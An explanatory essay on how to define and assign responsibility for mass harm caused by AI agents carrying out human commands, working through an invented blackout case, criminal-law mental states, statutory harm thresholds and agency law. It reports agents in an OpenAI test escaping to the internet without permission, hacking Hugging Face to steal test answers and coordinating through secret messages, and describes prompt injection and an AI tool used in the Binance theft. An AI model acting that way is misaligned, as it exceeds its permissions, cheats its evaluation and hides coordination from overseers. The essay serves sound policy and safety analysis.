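# Catastrophes caused by AI agents acting on human commands: what counts as one, and who is responsible

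## AI agents, commands and the question

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to carry out a task. A commanded catastrophe is mass harm that an AI agent causes while carrying out a human command. The blackout case, an invented example, shows why such events are hard to classify.

A trader tells an AI agent to make money on electricity contracts by Friday. Before the week ends, the agent causes a blackout that kills or seriously injures sixty people and does $700 million in property damage. The agent's actions and their consequences are the same in all four versions of this story, but the trader's state of mind differs.

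- Version A: the trader wanted the blackout and ordered it.
- Version B: she did not ask for a blackout, but she knew that one would come and did not mind.
- Version C: she suspected that something was wrong with the agent's plan and arranged to hear no more about it.
- Version D: she had no idea.

Whether the event is a catastrophe and who is to blame for it are separate questions. The number of casualties is the same in all four versions. An ambulance crew on the night of the blackout could not tell version A from version D, and would not need to. Anyone who calls version A a catastrophe and version D bad luck has to name a difference between them other than the trader's guilt.

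A person can also be to blame when no harm occurs. Suppose the trader gives the order in version A, but the grid's engineers keep the power on. Most people would still judge her more harshly than the trader in version D, whose agent left 60 people dead or badly hurt.

The two questions overlap in one kind of definition. Someone drafting a law, or a list of things that an AI model must never do on request, may want a category narrower than mass harm, covering only cases where a human wanted the harm or did not care about it. Such a test depends on the size of the harm (usually a numerical threshold), the command, and the commander's state of mind. The last part comes from the question of blame, and including it rules out version D, however large the harm.

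### Agents and the people around them

Published definitions of an agent mostly agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a system that can adapt as it works through complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) adds that an agent makes plans and copes with uncertain outcomes. It also reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and continued to rise into 2026, and that agents became more autonomous as their numbers grew.

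The words about oversight are the important ones for the blackout case. A person who swings a hammer sees where it lands, but the trader states a goal at the start of the week and may look only at a profit figure at the end. In between, the agent takes many steps that she did not choose. Without that gap in oversight, version C would hardly be possible and version D would be rare.

A command is an instruction that sets an agent to work. It can name the act itself, as the trader's order does in version A, or only the goal, as "make money on electricity contracts by Friday" does in the other versions. It can also be a standing rule, such as a rule to buy whenever the price falls below a certain level, which may keep producing actions long after the person who wrote it has stopped thinking about it.

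The commander is the person or organisation whose instruction the agent is carrying out. This is narrower than the usual word, "user". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an agent's user is whoever issues the initial request for its services, and that can be another AI system. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. An AI system cannot be a commander, so if the trader's agent hands half the job to a second agent, the trader is the commander of both.

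The developer is the company that trained the AI model. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it access to tools. Suppose the deployer in the blackout case is the trading firm, which connected the agent to its accounts. A trader who had set up the agent alone at home would be both deployer and commander.

Usage varies in borderline cases. Bengio and colleagues apply "developer" to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, so a trading firm that customised its agent might qualify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, lists developers, deployers and users separately from "affected stakeholders", whom an AI system's decisions or outputs affect only indirectly. The 60 casualties belong in that last group, because they gave no command and had no say in which tools the agent received.

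### Between misuse and loss of control

Writers on AI disasters rely heavily on two ideas, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that results from a person directing an AI system to a harmful end. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This definition of loss of control closely follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), but others exist.

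Version A is misuse on any reading. An agent need not malfunction to be misused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system may be doing exactly what its user asked. The harmful aim comes from the person, and the system extends what that person can do, so, as the paper says, following instructions correctly cannot prevent the harm when the instruction is itself the problem. But "misuse" is a word for tools, and it leaves out that the agent worked out how to carry out the trader's order and then did so.

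Version B is harder to classify. The trader wants to profit from electricity contracts, which is not harmful in itself, and she accepts the blackout as a side effect. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) lists the three usual labels for an AI disaster. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it happened through error. The trader does not want the blackout for its own sake, and she makes no error. The agent is pursuing her goal, with no obvious rival goal of its own. Grace found the labels less helpful when she applied them to a specific scenario in which a person knowingly accepts a bad outcome for others.

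In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind group risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They similarly warn that their groups overlap and do not cover everything. Their example of an innocent mistake is a power cut caused by an agent that runs a grid and does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance. Version D comes close to that example if neither the agent nor the trader had anything to warn them of a blackout. The resemblance is weaker if the agent's plan depended on the blackout and only the trader was unaware of it.

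Loss of control fits no better, because nothing in the case suggests that the agent would have resisted if the trader had called it off. In versions A and B she had every opportunity to do so, but she let it run. The phrase is still tempting because the people who would have stopped the agent were not the ones operating it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes loss of control from the developer's side, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A developer that had forbidden such uses and learned of the blackout from the news might think that description fair.

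The labels matter because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this added risk is possible in principle. The blackout case partly supports their argument. A more obedient agent makes the order in version A more likely to succeed. In version D, however, better alignment could help prevent the blackout, since an agent that acted more closely on what the trader would have wanted, had she known, would have dropped the plan or asked her first.

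### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with the differences between the four versions. In 1962 the American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code*, a model text for US state legislatures to adopt or adapt, with no legal force of its own. Section 2.02 sets out four states of mind. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the section is aimed mainly at legislatures, and was meant to persuade them to give up older terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Many legislatures revised their laws. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose provisions show the code's influence, and New Hampshire's statute *General Requirements of Culpability* lists the same four states of mind in the same order.

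For a result such as a blackout, they run from the most blameworthy to the least as follows.

| State of mind | Test | Everyday example | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A tenant floods her bathroom to ruin the ceiling of the neighbour below | A |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She cuts through a water pipe to reach a lost ring, sure that the water will ruin his ceiling | B |
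| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She goes out with the bath running, aware that it may well overflow | C, which can also be knowledge |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | She forgets that the bath is running | D, unless she was blameless |

Desire separates purpose from knowledge. The tenant expects the flood in both cases but wants it only in the first. Knowledge and recklessness differ in how likely the person thinks the result is. Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless person has noticed the risk.

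Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the conduct or care expected of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so an ordinary lapse, such as leaving the bath taps running, might not qualify. The risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. A surgeon may justifiably run a substantial risk of killing a patient in an attempt to save him, but making a profit by Friday is a much weaker reason to put a city's power supply at risk.

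All of this concerns the trader's mind, not the agent's. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, but it does not list AI agents. Under this definition, a trading firm that gives a command could have a state of mind in the legal sense.

Version A involves purpose as to the blackout. The deaths must be assessed separately, because section 2.02 applies the test to each material element of an offence. A trader who ordered the blackout but hoped nobody would be harmed acted purposely as to the blackout, and knowingly or recklessly as to the deaths, depending on how certain they seemed to her.

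In version B the trader acted with knowledge. She did not mind the blackout, but a trader who dreaded it and went ahead would also have acted with knowledge. Her attitude is indifference, which means not caring whether a harm happens, with at least some awareness that it may. Indifference has no row in the table because a person can be indifferent to a harm she is sure of or to one she thinks merely possible.

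Version C is a case of wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. If the trader was conscious of a substantial risk and went ahead, she was reckless. Section 2.02(7) can raise that to knowledge. Where an offence requires knowledge of a particular fact, a person counts as knowing it if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. The rule doesn't mention avoiding the truth, so the strength of her suspicion matters more than the trouble she took to stay ignorant.

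The trader in version D was negligent only if she should have seen the danger and her failure to see it was gross. Even then she might have committed no crime, because under section 2.02 an offence that doesn't specify a state of mind requires at least recklessness. If a reasonable person in her place would also have missed the risk, she had none of the four states of mind. Any blame then lies with the deployer, the developer or someone else, though possibly nobody is to blame.

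## How much harm makes a catastrophe

The blackout kills or seriously injures 60 people and causes $700 million in property damage. Some published definitions of catastrophe include an event of that size, while others have thresholds thousands of times higher.

### The numbers in use

California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on frontier models, the AI models that take the most computing power to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law's text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025).

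New York's threshold was higher at first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first signed version of the RAISE Act, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figures.

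The duties tied to the threshold also changed. The first version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act concentrates on transparency and reporting, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. Developers can accept a low threshold more easily if crossing it means filing a report rather than withholding a product.

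Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024. The copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) refers to either "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI has two widely different thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says there that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework*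 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used it two weeks later to classify a new model.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also set the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but its definition of those levels includes no casualty figure.

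In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They set no exact threshold between the two. They define an existential catastrophe as one that ends intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its quality of life.

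The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines three grades of severity. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

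The last column of the table applies each definition to the blackout, assuming that the agent runs on a frontier model and that its conduct is of a kind the statutes list. It uses the Playbook only to gauge the blackout's size, since the blackout may not be a loss of control.

| Definition | People | Money | Does it cover the blackout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, on casualties |
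| RAISE Act as first signed (New York, 2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, on casualties |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Yes, on money |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Only if more than 50 of the 60 died |
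| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "Severe harm", no number | No number | Unclear |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | 10,000 deaths too few, 10 million enough | $10 billion too little, $10 trillion enough | No |
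| Existential catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life | No number | No |
| Loss of Control Playbook (Stix and colleagues) | No number | Deviation below about $1.4 billion, bounded above it, strict at the level of extinction | It is a deviation |

SB 53 and SB 1047 both cover the blackout, but for different reasons. It qualifies under SB 53 because of the 60 casualties; the $700 million would not have been enough. Under SB 1047 the $700 million is enough, so nobody would have to decide whether 60 people amount to mass casualties. If the blackout had hurt only 40 people, SB 1047 would still cover it, but SB 53 would not.

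It also matters whether a threshold counts injuries. Suppose 30 of the 60 people died and the other 30 were seriously injured. SB 53 would still cover the blackout, but the death toll would fall short of the figure in OpenAI's compliance document, which mentions only deaths. That figure may not be a strict minimum, because OpenAI's definition "includes" risks of that size. Summaries of the law can also mislead by leaving out injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives both states' thresholds in deaths alone.

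The Playbook's verdict is the least secure in the table because it depends on the choice of threshold. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. Those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, far more than the cost of the blackout. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is the highest economic threshold in a 2011 US government risk assessment ($1 billion, for cyberattacks on data) adjusted for inflation. The same assessment has a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If the trader's agent broke into the grid's control systems, this lower threshold would apply, and the blackout would count as a national-level event because the damage would be several times that amount.

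Deaths affect the Playbook's grade only if someone assigns them a dollar value. At $12 million a life, which is within the range US federal agencies use, 60 deaths would add $720 million and bring the total to just over $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure and that none of their boundaries is exact. As one alternative, they suggest scoring the damage to each affected person's health between 0 and 1.

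### Choices behind the numbers

Suppose the agent had caused six smaller blackouts during the week, each hurting ten people. SB 53 would cover them only if all six counted as a single incident. Coverage would have been easier to argue under the July 2025 draft, which applied to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although its casualty threshold was more than 100 people (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 1047 allowed for a series of cyberattacks, and the first RAISE Act had no single-incident requirement.

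This restriction matters a great deal for AI agents, because a standing rule can keep an agent doing modest harm for months, and copies of one agent can work for thousands of commanders at once. But accumulated harm is hard to define. Over enough years, any widely used product will contribute to 50 serious injuries. Ladders do, but few people would call those injuries a catastrophe. A definition that adds up separate incidents therefore needs another limit, such as a common cause or a fixed period.

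Another choice is whether the threshold applies to an event or to the risk of one. SB 53 applies its thresholds to risk, so it can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. Large developers must publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The blackout itself would be a "critical safety incident", a category that includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

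Under this wording, a blackout nobody could have foreseen might not qualify by that route, however many people it hurt. The trader's ignorance in version D would not decide whether the blackout was foreseeable, because the duties in SB 53 fall on developers. If the developer's testers had seen agents make similar plans, the risk would have been foreseeable. The first RAISE Act avoided this difficulty by defining critical harm as the deaths, injuries and damage themselves.

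The money figures also depend on what counts as a loss. A blackout can stop factories and depress share prices as well as ruin equipment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to economic damage in general, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count only damage to or loss of property. Both laws also exclude falls in equity value, as the Assembly committee's September analysis of *SB 53* (2025) notes for California. If the blackout caused $700 million in property damage and wiped $5 billion off the value of the power company's shares, only the $700 million would count under these laws.

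None of the figures measures a loss of power or freedom. If a commander used an agent to take over a small country's government, and nobody died or lost property, the harm would be zero by SB 53's numbers. SB 1047 might have covered the takeover, because it included other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes among the risks it covers. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of existential catastrophe could include a permanent worldwide tyranny that killed nobody, but the takeover of a single country would be too small to count.

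The Playbook comes closer to measuring lasting harm, because it grades events by persistence as well as severity. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harm already under way. A bloodless takeover could score low on severity and high on persistence. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their persistence scores add no information. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain.

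Definitions also differ on how large a part AI must play in causing the harm. SB 53 requires a material contribution. The first RAISE Act and SB 1047 covered harm that AI "caused or materially enabled". An earlier draft of SB 1047 was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter still, and applied to devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it.

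The choice of causation test can change the casualty count. Suppose 20 of the 60 casualties were patients in a hospital whose neglected backup generator failed to start. The agent contributed materially to their deaths and injuries, since they would not have needed the generator if the power had stayed on. But under a test of direct causation, the hospital might be blamed for those 20 and the agent for only 40, which is below SB 53's threshold. The draft of SB 1047 could exclude the whole event, even though the agent carried out the whole blackout. If the trader could have hired a criminal gang to black out the city just as easily, the harm would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without AI.

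### The commander's intention

None of the size tests in the table depends on what the trader wanted, so each gives the same result for versions A to D. A drafter could change that by requiring intention as well as a minimum amount of harm, or by setting a lower threshold when the harm was intended. For example, ten casualties might be enough if the commander wanted the harm, while more than 50 might be needed otherwise.

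Genocide is the best-known precedent for giving intention such a role. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines it as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and one of the listed acts, forcibly transferring children to another group, need not kill anyone. Since intention can put an act among the gravest crimes in international law, a definition of AI catastrophe may not need a minimum death toll either.

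The comparison has limits. Size still matters in genocide, because international tribunals have held that an intent to destroy a group "in part" must concern a substantial part of it. Genocide is also a crime, which needs a perpetrator, whereas an event such as an earthquake can be a catastrophe without anybody intending it.

Failed attempts are a better reason to count intention. If engineers block the attempt in version A, the night counts as uneventful under a definition based on results. Yet the trader wanted a disaster and had an agent that tried to cause one. Fixing the weakness the agent found may not be enough, because the trader can send it to look for another.

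SB 53 would probably not cover what happened that night. Legislators narrowed several of its incident categories to cases that result in harm, according to the committee's September analysis. The first RAISE Act was broader and covered certain incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including unauthorised use of a frontier model. This suggests a law can deal with failed attempts by making them reportable, without changing the number of casualties that makes a catastrophe.

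The main argument against counting intention is that the victims lose the same thing whether or not the harm was intended. A family whose father died when his ventilator stopped needs the same help in version D as in version A. A higher threshold for unintended harm would also draw attention away from faults that may be widespread. The danger in version A comes from one trader, but in version D every firm that uses the same agent could be about to cause the same accident.

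Intention is also hard to establish quickly. Under the amended RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days, and both laws require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Within these deadlines, a developer could get a rough casualty count from hospitals and might find the trader's command in its records. But the command is the same in versions B, C and D. If only intended or knowingly accepted harm counted, a developer that didn't want to report could assume that she meant no harm. Courts have taken years to settle such questions. Bosnia and Herzegovina brought its genocide case against what was then Yugoslavia in 1993, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007.

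A rule about human conduct can even have the opposite effect to the one supporters of an intention test want. Under the first RAISE Act, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose the blackout had hurt 100 people, enough to meet that Act's threshold. The trader in version A looks much more like someone who inflicted harm than the trader in version D does, so the deliberate blackout could have been harder to count as critical harm than the accidental one.

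These objections are strongest for definitions that people apply after an event, when there are casualties to count. An AI model deciding whether to refuse an order has no casualties to count, so it can consider only the harm the commander seems to want and the harm the plan is likely to cause.

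## When an AI agent's action counts as commanded

All four blackouts are commanded catastrophes because they happen while the agent is carrying out the trader's command. Whether she commanded the blackout itself is a separate question, and in every version except A, the answer depends on how much a command covers beyond its exact words.

### From the instruction to the act

The law of agency deals with a similar problem among people. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a human agent such as a broker has authority to do what the client's words state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the client's objectives as the broker reasonably understands them. The rule mostly decides whether the client must honour a deal the broker made, so it can't settle guilt. But it offers a way to sort an AI agent's steps into the act named in the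 command, the means a reasonable person would expect, and means nobody would expect.

Suppose the trader in version A orders the agent to "black out the city on Thursday night". She has commanded the blackout and also the break-in at the grid's control system, because there are few other ways to black out a city from a computer. If the agent instead threatens a grid engineer's children until he opens the breakers, she has still commanded the blackout, but not the threats, unless something had led her to expect them.

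A person who commands an act doesn't necessarily command its results. If the trader tells the agent to switch off one substation, and doesn't know that a hospital depends on it, she commanded the switching-off but not the deaths in the hospital.

When a command names only a goal, whether an agent's action counts as commanded depends on the means it uses. Suppose a trader tells an agent to "make money on electricity contracts by Friday". The command plainly covers studying weather forecasts and buying and selling contracts. It probably covers some aggressive bidding that a more cautious trader would avoid. It does not cover sabotaging the grid. But the trader can extend the command later. If the agent shows her a plan with the sabotage in step nine and she replies "go ahead", she has commanded the sabotage just as much as if it had been her own idea.

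"Expect" is ambiguous here, and an incident from the summer of 2026 shows why that matters. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. Few people would have predicted this, but the next company to set such a test could do so fairly easily. If "expect" meant "predict", the same break-in would be uncommanded the first time and commanded the second, even though the instruction was the same.

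It makes more sense to judge what was commanded by what a reasonable person would take the words to permit. Someone who lends a car to a notoriously bad driver can predict a dent without having asked for one. Similarly, a commander who knows about past break-ins may be negligent if she repeats the instruction without precautions, but the break-ins do not become part of her command just because they are common.

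Standing instructions are harder to judge because the agent carries them out unattended. Suppose the trader's firm owns batteries that back up the local grid, and she tells the agent to sell their power whenever the price rises above a set level. Her instruction names the act of selling, so she commanded every sale, including those at three in the morning. In a long cold snap the price stays high, and the agent sells until the batteries are empty, which causes a blackout. As with the substation, she commanded the sales but not the blackout. A human employee would probably have called someone before selling the last of the power.

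A standing instruction can also keep running after its author leaves the job. If the trader leaves the firm in March and the rule is still running in October, the firm is the commander, even if nobody there remembers writing the rule, because the agent is now carrying out the firm's rule. A firm can guard against this by making every rule expire unless someone renews it.

### Instructions passed between agents

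Agents can hand parts of a job to other agents, and the instruction may change as they do. The trader asks her agent for a profit. Her agent tells a second agent to reduce the power supply in the north of the city, and the second agent tells a third to disable a substation. The third agent does exactly what it was told, but nobody would take the trader's request for a profit to permit disabling a substation.

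The trader's words are the right measure because only a human instruction can make a step commanded. If an AI system could be a commander, any act would become commanded as soon as one agent told another to do it. In the OpenAI incident, agents left secret messages for each other on a message board. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many may have been acting on what another agent had written, but the human instruction was to take a test, and a reasonable person would not read that as permission to attack another company.

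Commanders who know how their agent interprets certain requests are an exception. If the trader has learned that her agent responds to requests for "creative" trading with sabotage, she can order sabotage by asking for creative trading. It is fair to hold her to what she meant, even though a stranger would not understand the order.

A step can also have more than one commander. Suppose the second agent belongs to a contractor, whose standing rule lets the agent cut off any customer without checking for hospitals. The trader's agent asks for lower demand, and the contractor's agent cuts off a hospital. The contractor's rule permitted the cut, so the contractor commanded it. The trader also commanded it if she had asked for disconnections, but not if she had asked only for a profit.

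### Planted instructions and the Binance theft

Outsiders can also try to command an agent by hiding an order in text it will read, such as an email it has to summarise. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Another way is to take over the computer or account of someone whose instructions the agent already accepts.

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance and used one of the company's AI tools during the theft. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies the accusation.

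The preparations took five months, according to Binance's incident report, as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June one of Binance's wallet engineers searched online for a programming tool and installed an infected copy. The company noticed and gave him a new computer, but by then the attackers knew what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, claiming to represent a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

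On October 20 the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million XRP, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The AI tool helped the thieves get in, but the script was used for the theft itself. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

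The tool was following the thieves' command, whether they typed requests to it themselves or planted them in something it read. This is true even though the requests may have looked like the engineer's and Binance had provided the tool for its own purposes. If the commander were the person whose computer or account an instruction came from, the engineer might have commanded a raid on his own employer. And just as a thief can drive a stolen car, a person can command a tool without having the right to, or else nobody would have commanded the raid.

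Binance's part is a matter of responsibility, because a deployer decides what its tools can reach. That doesn't make the break-in Binance's command.

An outsider commands an agent's action by planting an instruction that the agent obeys, but not by feeding it false information. If an outsider fakes a news report about a power station failure and the trader's agent buys contracts in response, the agent is still carrying out the trader's command. If the fake report contains a hidden instruction to open the grid's breakers and the agent obeys, the outsider commanded that step, but the trader's command still covers the rest of the day's trading.

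### The oversight test in SB 53

California's SB 53 does not make catastrophic risk depend on whether a human commanded the act. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident that is large enough to count must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
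- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons counts no matter how closely a human supervises the model. Helping a terrorist make nerve gas counts even if he checks every line of the model's advice. Cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model.

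This has an odd result in version A. Suppose the trader orders the agent to break into the grid's control system and then goes to bed. The agent works alone, so the attack qualifies. Now suppose she stays at her screen all night, approves each step and redirects the agent whenever a password fails. The blackout and the 60 casualties are the same, but the agent has had a great deal of human supervision, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. A higher death toll, even 60,000, would not change that.

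SB 53 does not define "meaningful", which leaves some room to argue. A lawyer could argue that oversight is only meaningful if its purpose is to prevent harm, so a trader who urges the agent on is not overseeing it. The law's findings offer some support, since they mention malicious uses as well as malfunctions as sources of catastrophic risk and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. But the condition also refers to intervention and supervision, and in ordinary English a person who directs a burglary supervises it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarised this part of the definition as "autonomous", which fits the narrower reading.

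Because the oversight must be "meaningful", a token supervisor does not exempt an attack from the law. If the agent takes thousands of steps an hour and the trader clicks "approve" without reading them, her oversight is probably not meaningful. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* leaves out this qualifier when it paraphrases the equivalent condition in New York's law as "no human oversight", which would exclude far more attacks.

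Giving the command presumably does not count as oversight. Almost every agent starts from a human instruction, so if that were enough, hardly any attack would qualify. The law therefore most clearly covers an agent that pursues a goal or standing rule unattended, provided that its conduct is on the law's list. In versions B to D, an agent that broke into the grid would have carried out a cyberattack. Causing the blackout purely by trading would not be a cyberattack, so it would qualify only if the same conduct by a human would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. Murder requires a guilty mind, and SB 53 does not specify what state of mind to imagine for the human in the agent's place.

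### How the wording changed

Earlier texts would have treated the supervised attack differently. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version of SB 1047 that both houses passed, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a human supervised them. It also covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. It covered other crimes only if the model acted with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision, which is an easier condition to meet than having no meaningful oversight.

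SB 53 began with a broader definition. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, lists the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" with no condition about oversight. The September 5 version added the condition and dropped the word "assist". The committee's September analysis includes narrower definitions among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

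The wording of New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The New York State Senate's bill as introduced required "limited human intervention", and its later text, which became the first signed version, required "no meaningful human intervention". Neither version had a separate rule for cyberattacks. But "intervention" is narrower than the wording in SB 53. If the trader watched the attack all night without touching a key, she oversaw it but didn't intervene, so the first signed version of the RAISE Act could have covered the attack, while SB 53 apparently does not.

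The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended the RAISE Act to adopt California's list and its condition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk. But New York's findings don't mention malicious use or hacking, so the argument for a generous reading of "meaningful" is weaker there.

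The table sets the size thresholds aside and applies each text to an attack on the grid that the trader steers throughout.

| Text | Condition for cyberattacks | Condition for other crimes | Exclusion for lawful federal activity | Covers the steered attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | None, if the target is critical infrastructure | Limited oversight, intervention or supervision | No | Yes |
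| SB 53, July 2025 draft | None | Limited intervention | No | Yes |
| SB 53 as enacted (2025) | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Same | Yes | Apparently not |
| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | No meaningful intervention | Same | No | Probably not |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Same | Yes | Apparently not |

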